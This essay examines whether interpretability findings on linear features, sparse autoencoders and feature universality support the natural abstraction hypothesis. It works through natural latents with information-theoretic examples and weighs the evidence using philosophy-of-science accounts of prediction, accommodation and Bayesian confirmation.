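# Did the discovery of linear features in neural networks vindicate the natural abstraction hypothesis?

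## What does abstraction theory claim, and what did interpretability find?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that most physical systems have short summaries that capture everything about them that matters from a distance, that human concepts such as "tree" or "temperature" pick out these summaries, and that many other kinds of mind, including artificial ones, will come to use them too. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), has worked on the idea since about 2020, more recently with David Lorell. Abstraction theory is the hypothesis together with the mathematics they have developed to make it precise.

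Interpretability is a separate field with the more practical aim of working out what goes on inside a trained neural network. Over roughly the same years, its researchers found that networks store many concepts as directions in a space of internal activity, that a fairly simple algorithm can extract these directions without being given a list of concepts, and that separately trained networks often learn matching directions. These findings sound much like the hypothesis, but whether they confirm it depends on the details of both.

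### Three claims and a box of gas

Wentworth's interest in concepts comes from a worry about values. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly anyone cares about a quantum state as such. So anyone who wants a machine to act on human values needs some way of getting from the machine's description of the world to the human one. If both descriptions use the same concepts, much of that problem goes away. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a research plan that he posted in 2021, Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

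- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself carries all the information that is relevant far away.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- *Convergence*: many different cognitive architectures learn roughly the same summaries and use them.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or much later in time. A gear consists of a vast number of jostling atoms, but the rest of the gearbox responds only to the gear's angle of rotation. An engineer can treat a resistor as a single number, its resistance, because noise in the wire drowns out the motion of the resistor's molecules long before that motion could affect another component.

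The clearest of Wentworth's examples is a box of balls that bounce without losing energy, which is how physicists model an ideal gas. A complete description lists the position and velocity of every ball, six numbers each, so N balls need 6N numbers. Even if an observer measures all of them almost perfectly, each collision magnifies any remaining error, because a ball that strikes another at a slightly different point leaves at a different angle, which changes its later collisions. After enough collisions, the measurements no longer help predict where any ball is. The bouncing never changes the total energy, the number of balls or the volume of the box, so an observer who wants to predict the state of the box much later can keep those three numbers and discard the 6N without losing any usable information. The ideal gas law rests on the same abstraction.

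All three sub-claims look right for the gas in the box. The summary is tiny, physicists use it, and any other predictor would have nothing else to rely on. But this is about the most favorable case possible, because conservation laws supply the summary, and no conservation law does the same for a concept like "tree". Human-compatibility, as Wentworth words it, also concerns day-to-day thought, which rarely involves the total energy of a gas. Even physicists only settled on the conservation of energy in the nineteenth century. So the example shows how a natural abstraction could arise, but it gives much less reason to think that ordinary concepts arise in the same way.

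Wentworth classed abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. He considered convergence more mathematical and hoped to find theorems for it, using experiments to show which theorems to look for. He proposed a type of experiment for each claim. For abstractability, researchers would simulate something realistic in low-level detail and check whether the information that survives at a distance is low-dimensional. For human-compatibility, they would check whether people recognise that information. For convergence, they would train a predictor in a simulated environment whose abstractions they already know, and look for those abstractions inside the trained model. The convergence experiment most resembles interpretability research, but interpretability researchers mostly study networks trained on real text and images, for which nobody has an independent list of the abstractions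 the network ought to find.

### Natural latents

"The information relevant far away" is still a loose phrase. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces it with a definition from information theory. The definition concerns latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly but that help explain what people observe.

*A visual guide to natural latents* introduces the idea with a mixed sample of tulips and sunflowers, measured by height and colour. The tulips are red and under a metre tall, and the sunflowers are yellow and mostly over a metre and a half, so height and colour correlate strongly. The latent is the species, which accounts for the whole correlation because, within either species, knowing a plant's colour doesn't help in guessing its height. Either measurement is also enough to identify the species. For example, a red plant must be a tulip whatever its height.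 Species therefore captures all the information that height and colour share, and only that information.

Two standard quantities, both in bits, turn this into a definition. The conditional entropy H(L | X) is the average uncertainty about L that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero when X determines L. The conditional mutual information I(X1; X2 | L) is the average amount by which learning X1 reduces uncertainty about X2 for someone who already knows L. It is zero when X1 and X2 are independent given L. For two observables X1 and X2, a latent L is a natural latent when it satisfies both of these conditions, exactly or to within a small error ε:

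*Mediation*: I(X1; X2 | L) ≈ 0

*Redundancy*: H(L | X1) ≈ 0 and H(L | X2) ≈ 0

Wentworth and Lorell write Λ for the latent and use the redundancy condition above, H(Λ | Xi) ≤ ε for every observable Xi. They state the mediation condition differently, as a bound on a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. Here it compares the true joint distribution of Λ, X1 and X2 with the product P[Λ] P[X1 | Λ] P[X2 | Λ], in which the observables are connected only through Λ. With two observables, this divergence equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), so their mediation condition agrees with the one above.

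Recording more information in a latent tends to make mediation easier to satisfy and redundancy harder. For example, Wentworth and Lorell imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and taking the median of each batch (in effect, whether heads or tails won). If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves only about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, so the median approximately satisfies redundancy. But it is a poor mediator. When heads wins the first batch by 900 to 100, the second batch will very probably be lopsided too, and you couldn't predict this from knowing only that heads won. The bias itself satisfies mediation exactly, because the batches are independent given the bias, but it fails redundancy because nobody can recover its later decimal places from a thousand flips.

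In a gas at thermal equilibrium, temperature is approximately a natural latent over chunks that are far enough apart not to disturb one another directly. Any one chunk is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are roughly independent, which gives mediation.

### Two shared bits

An exact case is easier to calculate with. Let A, B, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the observables be

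X1 = (A, B, N1) and X2 = (A, B, N2).

The observables X1 and X2 share A and B, and each also has one bit of private noise. Each has 3 bits of entropy, but their joint entropy is only 4 bits because A and B are counted only once. Their mutual information is therefore 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 bits.

The candidate is the pair L = (A, B). For mediation, once A and B are known, the only uncertainty left in X1 is N1, and the only uncertainty left in X2 is N2. N1 and N2 are independent and have 1 bit of uncertainty each, so X1 and X2 together have 2 bits left, and I(X1; X2 | L) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. For redundancy, A and B are the first two entries of X1, so H(L | X1) = 0, and the same holds for X2. Both conditions hold exactly, so (A, B) is a natural latent.

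Other candidates fail, and it is useful to see by how much. All figures are in bits.

| Candidate latent | Information still shared by X1 and X2, given the latent | Uncertainty about the latent, given X1 | Uncertainty about the latent, given X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A constant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (A, B, N1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (A, B, N1, N2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A alone is too small, since B still links the observables. Adding N1 makes the latent too big, since X2 contains no information about N1. Only the pair (A, B) and relabellings of its four possible values fit. For example, the pair (A, A xor B) fits, where A xor B is the bit that is 1 when A and B differ. Anyone who knows one pair can work out the other, so both contain the same information. The definition specifies what information a natural latent contains, but not how a mind or a machine represents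 it.

Natural latents also depend on how we divide the world into parts. If we instead divide the same four bits into Y1 = (A, N1) and Y2 = (B, N2), the parts have nothing in common, and no natural latent over them carries any information. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents agree on some division into observables. In the flower example, species is likewise natural relative to a particular set of data. *A visual guide to natural latents* points out that the model would have to change if somebody painted all the world's tulips blue.

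A natural latent does not always exist. An exact one exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and the observables are independent given that common value. The two shared bits meet this requirement, because the first two entries of X1 always match those of X2. A noisy copy fails it, as when X1 is a fair bit and X2 agrees with it 90% of the time. A constant latent then leaves 0.53 bits of mutual information unexplained, while using X1 itself as the latent leaves someone who sees only X2 with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it. Neither value is close to zero. The world may well contain many relationships like this, in which case the definition would apply to fewer concepts than the gas example suggests.

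There is a weaker form of redundancy too. In their draft of March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell asked only that one could drop any single observable without losing information about the latent. For two observables, *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* has this as

I(X2; L | X1) ≤ ε and I(X1; L | X2) ≤ ε,

alongside the usual mediation condition. Latents that pass this test are *stochastic* natural latents, and those that pass the stricter test with H are *deterministic*. Under the stochastic version X1 and X2 need not pin the latent down; they only have to be equally informative about it. In the example, toss an unrelated coin C and take L = (A, B, C). X1 leaves a full bit of uncertainty about this latent, so strict redundancy fails. But X2 is no help with C either, so I(X2; L | X1) = 0 and the weak version holds. It still excludes (A, B, N1), because X1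 contains a bit of that latent which X2 lacks.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gave an everyday example, in which a bathroom mirror fogs up and a person's goose pimples disappear at about the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the skin, and vice versa, but neither observation determines the exact temperature. That makes temperature a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is only whether the room is above or below the threshold. In the 2025 post, Wentworth and Lorell set out to prove that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error also exists. One step in the proof was invalid, and a new proof followed in August 2026. The choice between the two definitions therefore matters less than it might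 seem, though a particular latent can still satisfy only one of them.

Natural latents are defined this way mainly because of a theorem about when an agent can be sure it can translate its latents into those of another agent who makes the same predictions. Through this theorem, natural latents make the convergence sub-claim exact.

### What researchers found inside networks

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers that an input produces at each layer are called its *activations* at that layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) analyzed a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. Each token (a word or piece of a word) produces 512 activations at that layer, which together define a point in a 512-dimensional space.

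Looking for concepts in single neurons mostly fails. For example, one neuron in that model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A *direction* in activation space is a weighted combination of neurons, written as a unit vector d. The dot product d · x gives how far an activation vector x extends along that direction. A single neuron is the special case in which all the weight falls on one entry. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions. The weak form applies to many features, and the strong form to nearly all.

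Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, gave a vision network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The sum of the activations for the elephant and the ball came close to the activations for the joint picture. Over ten such cases, the match was clearly better than a baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), whereas adding the raw pixels did no better than the baseline. "Pink ball" minus "ball" also gives roughly the same vector as "pink elephant" minus "elephant", so at least in this part of the network there is one direction for pink. Ten cases are too few to establish a general law, but the result is surprising for a system with so many non-linear steps between picture and activations.

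A *linear probe* is the standard tool for finding the direction of a concept that the researcher already has in mind. To find a direction for French, for example, she labels passages of text as French or not, runs them through the network and records the activations x at some layer. She then fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · x + b is positive for the French passages and negative for the rest, and tests the result on passages she held back. If it classifies them well, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to distinguish French from other text. The probe can only find concepts that the researcher chose to look for, and a good score doesn't show that the network uses the direction. Testing that requires changing the activations along w and checking whether the network's output changes accordingly.

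*Superposition* means storing more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three directions at 120 degrees to one another, each representing a feature. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products of the resulting vector with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting negative values to zero, as many networks do, then recovers the features exactly. If two features are active at strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, so the same step recovers the right features at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every dot product is zero. The arrangement therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at a time. High-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so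 a layer can store many more features with little overlap between any two.

Superposition would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things. It would also mean, as *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes, that intervening on a single neuron can't isolate a single concept. But such neurons don't prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues ruled it out by training models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, and individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. Their explanation is that a language model can often achieve lower prediction error when a neuron represents several features ambiguously than when it represents one cleanly and ignores the others.

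A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers train it on the activations of the network under study, with no labels. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of non-negative strengths,

fi(x) = ReLU(We(x − bd) + be)i,

where We is a matrix of learned weights, bd and be are learned offsets, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions di from a learned dictionary:

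x̂ = bd + Σi fi(x) di.

Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α Σi |fi(x)|.

The squared term penalises bad reconstruction. The second term, an L1 penalty, penalises the total size of the fi, which drives most of them to zero for any one input. The constant α sets the balance between the two. The resulting dictionary has more directions than the layer has neurons, but only a few directions are active at a time. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 directions in detail. They read the passages that activated each direction most strongly, looked at its effect on the model's output, and argued that the typical direction has a meaning a person can state. They called the directions "features", but remained officially agnostic about whether a model really consists of such features or whether the features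 are only a convenient description after the fact.

Klindt and colleagues trace the method back well over a decade, to sparse coding of word vectors, the lists of numbers that earlier language software used for word meanings. In 2012, Murphy and colleagues tested how interpretable the vectors' dimensions were to people, and precision rose from 46% with a standard method to 92% with sparse codes. Word vectors at that time came from counts of which words occur together, so much of what sparse dictionaries reveal may already be present in simple statistics of text.

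*Feature universality* is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same or matching features. To test it, researchers feed two networks the same inputs and check whether some feature in the second switches on and off in step with a given feature in the first. They can't just match neurons by number, because which neuron learns what depends on the random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues thought their own results of this kind suggested that features have some existence beyond individual models. In 2024, Huh and colleagues went further with the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that capable models converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

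### Three findings, three relations to the theory

Linearity, sparse dictionaries and universality are separate findings, and they bear on abstraction theory in different ways. None of them measures abstractability, which is a claim about physical systems, not networks.

Linearity describes the format in which a network stores information. A network could store A and B along two separate directions, or assign each of their four combinations an arbitrary point in activation space, and the information would be the same. Mediation and redundancy don't distinguish between these arrangements, so crediting the theory with linearity would require a further argument about how networks store what they learn.

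Evidence from sparse dictionaries bears more closely on human-compatibility, since people can recognise many of the pieces into which the dictionaries decompose a network's activations. This result comes partly from the method, because the decoder can only add up directions, which builds in linearity, and the L1 penalty imposes sparsity whether or not the network's own computation is sparse.

Universality is relevant to the theory's convergence claim, and it is the finding that most resembles the theory. But Wentworth words that claim to cover a wide variety of cognitive architectures, while two language models that differ only in their random starting weights share the same architecture, training text and objective.

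## What is the argument that interpretability confirmed the theory, and what would make it sound?

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues published a method for translating text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent passages of text) from one model's format into another's. The method doesn't need any passages that both models have embedded. A reader on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of abstraction theory, asked Wentworth whether the result was evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

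Wentworth granted that the paper makes the hypothesis more probable, but he thought this was a poor way to treat published results. He assumes by default that researchers who publish empirical machine learning papers are not measuring what they think they are measuring, so he thought the right response to this one was "it's probably irrelevant". The reader then asked what kind of evidence would change his mind, and suggested comparing English with another language. Another participant in the thread took the paper more seriously and wrote that it arguably means aliens don't have alien ontologies, where an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to divide up the world.

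A commenter elsewhere on the forum gave a concrete reason for this doubt: embeddings may also record statistics such as how often each word occurs in a passage. A program could use these statistics to match much of one model's embeddings to the other's, even if the two models had few concepts in common.

### Who thinks the findings support the theory?

Few people have claimed outright that interpretability vindicated abstraction theory. More often, writers put the theory and the findings side by side and leave the reader to connect them. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, lists feature universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis as related topics. It includes the paper by Huh and colleagues among the outputs of work on natural abstractions, though it names none of them among the people working on the subject.

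In their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) use the theory's vocabulary to describe interpretability findings, but they don't present this as a test of Wentworth's ideas. They describe concepts such as "tree" and "velocity" as summaries that discard low-level detail, and write that networks can capture such natural abstractions in their features. One LessWrong reader went a little further, calling a study of nearly sixty scientific models "useful empirical evidence" for the hypothesis because the models' representations of molecules were highly aligned. The reader admitted to not having followed the research.

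*An Ontology of Representations* (2026) gives the clearest description of a movement in favour of vindication. It groups the natural abstraction hypothesis with feature universality and the Platonic representation hypothesis, and criticises a "pervasive optimism" about them among people who work on interpretability and AI safety. The essay accepts that current systems converge, but disputes the conclusion that they are converging on the objective structure of the world.

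Wentworth himself treats the matter as unfinished. In *The Plan* (2025), his latest yearly account of his research, he describes how one might study natural abstractions by training networks of several architectures on several datasets and checking whether they converge on what they represent and how they represent it. He calls this work wide open and says that most of what is called interpretability is not particularly relevant to it.

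### The argument at its strongest

So the argument for vindication mostly exists as a suggestion. Written out, it goes like this:

1. According to abstraction theory, many different kinds of learner will converge on the same simple concepts, and people will recognise those concepts as their own.
2. Interpretability researchers looked inside neural networks and found simple, recognisable concepts, many of which recur in networks trained separately.
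3. On rival views, the contents of a neural network should have been inscrutable or alien.
4. The findings therefore make abstraction theory more credible than it was.

This is a good argument on its face. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, without a list of concepts to learn, and its hardware has little in common with a brain. Yet Bricken and colleagues extracted thousands of directions from one and could say what the typical direction meant. Their result would be a strange coincidence if concepts were arbitrary conventions or quirks of human biology.

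The argument is stronger if the features that networks share with each other are also the ones they share with us. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes the universal representation hypothesis, which holds that features common to independently trained networks are especially likely to match responses in the human brain, while features peculiar to one network need not match anything. Abstraction theory can explain this pattern, since networks and brains would both be picking up the same structure in the world. *Representing Beauty* (2025) argues that similar training data and architectures are not the only reason networks agree, because brains have neither and still converge with deep networks. This helps the argument only somewhat, because networks train on photographs and text, and people chose what to photograph and write.

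The phrase "simple, recognisable concepts, many of which recur" conflates three properties that need not occur together. *Xeno-Interpretability* distinguishes whether a representation is simple or complex in form, whether it is universal or peculiar to one system, and whether people can interpret it, and warns against treating these as one property. A feature that every large language model learned but no person could understand would support the theory's claim of convergence and count against its claim that natural abstractions match human concepts. Bereska and Gavves take this possibility seriously. They point to adversarial examples, which are images with changes too slight for a person to see that cause a network to misclassify them. On one interpretation, the network is relying on patterns that are real and useful to it but meaningless to people.

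A successful linear probe for French is evidence that one network represents French linearly and, to some extent, that the network uses human concepts, but it is no evidence that a second network has the same direction. Supporting the whole hypothesis would require showing that the same features are simple, shared across networks and recognisable to people, without first discarding the features that aren't.

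### What did the rivals expect?

The premise about rivals describes a view that someone has actually held. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, included the alienness of AI thought in a list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that an AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". He thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, were very unlikely to translate well into human thinking, even if we could see what lay behind its numbers.

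In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, posted in 2024, Wentworth guesses that he and Yudkowsky disagree about AI mainly because they disagree about natural abstraction. If natural abstraction basically fails, he would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable, because nobody could express a human goal in the machine's own concepts. He gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of perhaps 10–20%. The two camps have opposed expectations about the inside of a neural network, and it looks as though interpretability researchers have since checked them.

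But a comment beneath the post, evidently by Yudkowsky, narrows the disagreement. He expects an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with ours where the task is purely predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects less overlap for concepts tied to action, and least for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Whether something is easy depends on the effort it takes a thinker, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He says human values are heavily reflective, and so is corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it.

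On this version of the rival view, most of the well-known features are expected. Features for French, citations or web requests help a model predict text, and their boundaries don't depend on what the model finds difficult. Finding the concept "easy to understand" inside a language model wouldn't settle the question either, because representing human reflective concepts would help the model predict what people write, whether or not it would ever use those concepts in its own planning.

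A defender of the theory could fairly object that Yudkowsky made his comment after Bricken and colleagues had published their dictionaries, and that it sounds much milder than "utterly alien". Suspicion of theories that are fitted to the facts afterward should apply to rival theories too.

Another possible explanation is that networks simply learn the statistics of their training data. The speaker in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk about the mathematics of learning, says that training one architecture on totally different datasets produces completely different models, whereas different architectures trained on the same data often learn extremely similar representations. Anyone who believed this would have expected much universality without any theory of natural abstractions. *An Ontology of Representations* defends a philosophical version of this view, in which models converge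 on the statistical signature of the world at a human scale, as human instruments and theories record it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the possibility that the common structure comes instead from the algorithms that produce embeddings.

These alternatives are all compatible with abstraction theory. The statistics of text are presumably connected somehow to the structure of the world, and Wentworth would say that natural abstractions are where that connection is strongest. But the alternatives make the findings likely even without his theory. The argument for vindication therefore works best against someone who expected networks to be thoroughly alien. Persuading someone who expected networks to resemble their data would take a different kind of finding.

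### When does a fitting fact count?

Even if a rival theory did predict something else, it would still matter whether Wentworth and his colleagues had expected the findings or had fitted their theory to them afterwards, which philosophers call accommodation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute over this distinction to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory which correctly predicts a surprising result could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes are well suited to impress the ignorant, and found it strange that scientists should care about them.

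A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows the appeal of Whewell's side. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 results before the first toss, also ending in heads, and the first 99 predictions turn out to be right. Both now have the same theory about the 100 tosses and the same evidence for it, but almost anyone would rather bet on the second person's prediction for the final toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so it is far more likely that the second person has some reliable method, even if nobody can imagine what it is.

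This is why the order of events matters for abstraction theory. The claims people care about most concern systems that don't exist yet, and are the equivalent of the hundredth toss. If Wentworth made a correct forecast about neural networks by reasoning from gases and gears, we'd have some reason to trust the same reasoning about later machines. If he formed the theory by looking at neural networks, its agreement with them is much weaker evidence for his method.

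Accommodated facts can still support a hypothesis. Colin Howson gives the example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Someone draws a ticket many times, replacing it each time, and finds that 30% of the draws are black (the percentage is added here). She concludes that about 30% of the tickets are black. She built her hypothesis to fit the data, and the data support it very well. This is legitimate because she already had good reason to believe that every draw had the same chance of being black, and she needed the data only to estimate that chance.

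John Worrall builds a general account out of cases like this. He divides a theory into a core and the parameters that the core leaves open. The core of the wave theory of light, for example, is that light is a periodic disturbance in an elastic medium. It doesn't fix the wavelength of the light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work out that wavelength from the pattern of bright and dark fringes the light makes after passing through two slits, but then she can't also cite those fringes as evidence that light is a wave. They support the version of the theory with that wavelength only if something else supports the core. If that version also correctly predicts what happens with a single slit, that result supports the core as well.

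A fact is *use-novel* if the theorist did not use it to build the theory, even if everyone already knew it. Astronomers knew long before Copernicus that planets appear to loop backward in the sky. The loops still supported his theory, because they follow naturally if we watch the planets from a moving Earth, whereas astronomers who put the Earth at the centre had to add special circles to reproduce them. In his later work Worrall asks whether the theorist *needed* the fact to arrive at the theory, which we can judge without knowing what the theorist was thinking.

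The core of abstraction theory is that varied minds come to use the same summaries of the world. It doesn't specify how minds store those summaries. If a supporter adds that minds store them as directions in activation space, because that is what researchers found, the enlarged theory fits the finding, but the finding doesn't support the core. Convergence between networks is a better candidate, since it does seem to follow from the core. But the theory also doesn't specify how varied the minds have to be. If supporters decide this only after seeing which networks converged, they can't also count that convergence as evidence for the theory.

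Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explain the suspicion of accommodation in terms of overfitting. Real data contain errors, so a curve that passes through every point has usually captured the errors as well as the pattern, and it will predict new points badly. They imagine two scientists. Penny proposes a theory on the basis of part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all the data first. We should worry more that Annie has overfitted. One standard way to correct for this, due to Hirotugu Akaike, is to score a model by

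log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A parameter therefore has to improve the first term by more than 1 to be worth having. If a supporter of some theory adds a parameter and the first term rises by only 0.5, the score falls by 0.5, even though the theory now fits better.

Hitchcock and Sober also say that it makes no difference which data Penny and Annie had seen if they propose the same theory, or if we can compute and compare their theories' scores. Natural latents come closer to this situation, because their conditions are stated explicitly and anyone can check what they allow. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim in ordinary English about "most" physical systems and "a wide variety" of minds. Nobody can count its adjustable parameters, so the record of what its supporters said in advance matters more than it would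 for a theory stated in equations.

The same care applies to how researchers choose what to report. Deborah Mayo's standard is that a test supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis would probably have failed if it were false. She discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to turn up by chance, so finding a few did not severely test any hypothesis. *An Ontology of Representations* suggests that the evidence for universality may have a similar problem. Edge and curve detectors are easy to recognise across vision networks, and researchers report them. A neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs is harder to compare across networks and tends to go unreported. If so, the reported features will look more universal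 than features in general.

### Old evidence and a worked example

Bayesians measure support by comparing the probability of a theory before and after learning a fact. In 1980 Clark Glymour pointed out that this method seems to fail for facts we already know. If we are certain of a fact e, then P(e) = 1 and P(h | e) = P(h) for any theory h, so e can't support h. For a physicist who already knew about the odd drift in Mercury's orbit, the drift then couldn't support Einstein's general relativity, even though the theory explains it. Howson's answer is to use the probabilities we would have if we didn't know e.

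For abstraction theory, that means imagining a well-informed person who has never heard what interpretability found, and asking how surprised she would be. Hindsight can make us underestimate her surprise, because it now seems obvious that networks would contain a direction for French. Supporters can just as easily overestimate it by exaggerating how alien everyone expected networks to be. We also shouldn't imagine her as too ignorant. She may well know that Murphy and colleagues had extracted interpretable dimensions from word vectors in 2012, and if so, sparse dictionaries for language models will surprise her less.

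Her surprise enters the calculation through a ratio. For a theory T, a rival R and a finding E,

P(T | E) / P(R | E) = [P(T) / P(R)] × [P(E | T) / P(E | R)].

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the theory and its rival are the only options and start out equally probable. A finding with probability 0.9 under the theory and 0.8 under the rival has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and it raises the probability of the theory from 50% to 0.9 / 1.7, or about 53%. A finding with probability 0.7 under the theory and 0.1 under the rival has a ratio of 7, and it raises the probability of the theory from 50% to 0.7 / 0.8, or 87.5%.

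| Probability of the finding under the theory | Probability under the rival | Theory, if researchers find it | Theory, if they look and don't find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 25% |

The finding that fits the theory better is weaker evidence for it. A supporter who says "this is just what we'd expect" has told us only how likely the finding is if the theory is true (the left-hand column). The strength of the evidence depends at least as much on how likely the finding is if the theory is false (the column next to it). Alan Musgrave's definition of novelty includes this comparison, since he counts a prediction as novel if it doesn't also follow from the best rival theory available.

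Weak evidence can add up. It would take seventeen independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 to match one finding with a ratio of 7. But papers that compare transformers trained on overlapping collections of web text are far from independent. If the rival view is that shared data produce shared features, then after the first such finding, the next few were likely under either view.

We can also put a rough number on Wentworth's complaint about measurement. If there is an even chance that the experiment behind the stronger finding would have come out positive whatever was inside the networks, the probability of that finding is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 under the theory and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 under the rival. The ratio of these probabilities drops from 7 to about 1.5, and the theory's probability reaches only 61% instead of 87.5%. Someone who assumes, as Wentworth does by default,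 that a paper probably isn't measuring what its authors believe should expect most results to be weakened in this way, including the ones he would like to be true.

### If failures don't count, can successes?

The last column of the table is easy to forget, but anyone who would have treated a finding as support has to accept that its absence would have been a setback. Critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis complain that its defenders don't accept this.

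*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 LessWrong post, lists ways two systems might end up with different concepts and discusses whether a defender would count each as a failure of the hypothesis. A system with a black-and-white camera lacks the concept "blue" because its camera doesn't record color. A tarantula has no concept of Bulgaria because its brain is too simple. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that signals flowers at a certain distance, which most people lack because they have little use for it.

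To isolate the effect of goals, the post describes a hypothetical game on a board of 36 black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips the colour of pixels. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. An otherwise identical player wants a white border around a black centre. The author suspects that if both have to keep their programs short, the first will form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second will form "rim" and "middle".

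If defenders excuse all of these cases, the author argues, their claim becomes that minds converge if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. That is uncomfortably close to what the author calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, that systems converge if they are exactly the same in every respect. In the discussion below the post, the author says that when told lots of systems don't seem to converge, people repeatedly agree at once and move on to another part of the hypothesis, without treating the admission as evidence against it.

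*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds a similar problem in academic work on universality. If all well-optimised systems are assumed to share one representation, any system with a different representation must be badly optimised, and the difference is just noise. The paper compares this to the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Someone who reasons this way can explain away any amount of disagreement between networks.

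One defender of the hypothesis, answering *Abstractions are not Natural* point by point, accepts only some of the proposed excuses for a lack of convergence. The defender agrees that systems have to interact with mostly the same environment, but says they don't need similar senses, although systems with very different senses may need to be more capable before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The defender also says that a lack of convergence across different goals and constraints is one of the most canonical things that would falsify the hypothesis.

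The theory does commit to this, but only for systems that face pressure to develop fairly general abilities and do develop them. Weaker or narrower systems will use only some of the natural abstractions, which would explain the tarantula. This might also explain the pixel game, since each player only needs to fill in its own pattern. Another commenter suggests putting both players on one board, so that each has to predict what the other will do and therefore has a reason to learn the other's concepts.

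The defender also makes a prediction about weak systems. The natural abstractions of an environment are supposed to form a discrete set, so that even limited agents choose from the same list. One agent might represent how fast a gear is turning, and another its temperature, but agents shouldn't be spread evenly over every mixture of the two. Such a spread would count against the theory even if none of the agents was very capable.

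How strong, then, is the complaint about symmetry? In the extreme case it is a matter of arithmetic. The probability of a theory today must equal the average of its probabilities after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(T) = P(E) × P(T | E) + P(not E) × P(T | not E).

If failure would not change P(T), success can't change it either. But success can sometimes raise P(T) a lot even when failure would lower it only a little. For example, if a rare bird may survive in some forest, a week without a sighting is weak evidence that it's gone, while one clear photograph nearly settles that it's there. Say the chance of getting a photograph that week is 0.19 if the bird survives and 0.01 (from a mix-up or a hoax) if it doesn't. Starting from 50%, a week with no photograph lowers the probability of survival to 45%, while a photograph raises it to 95%.

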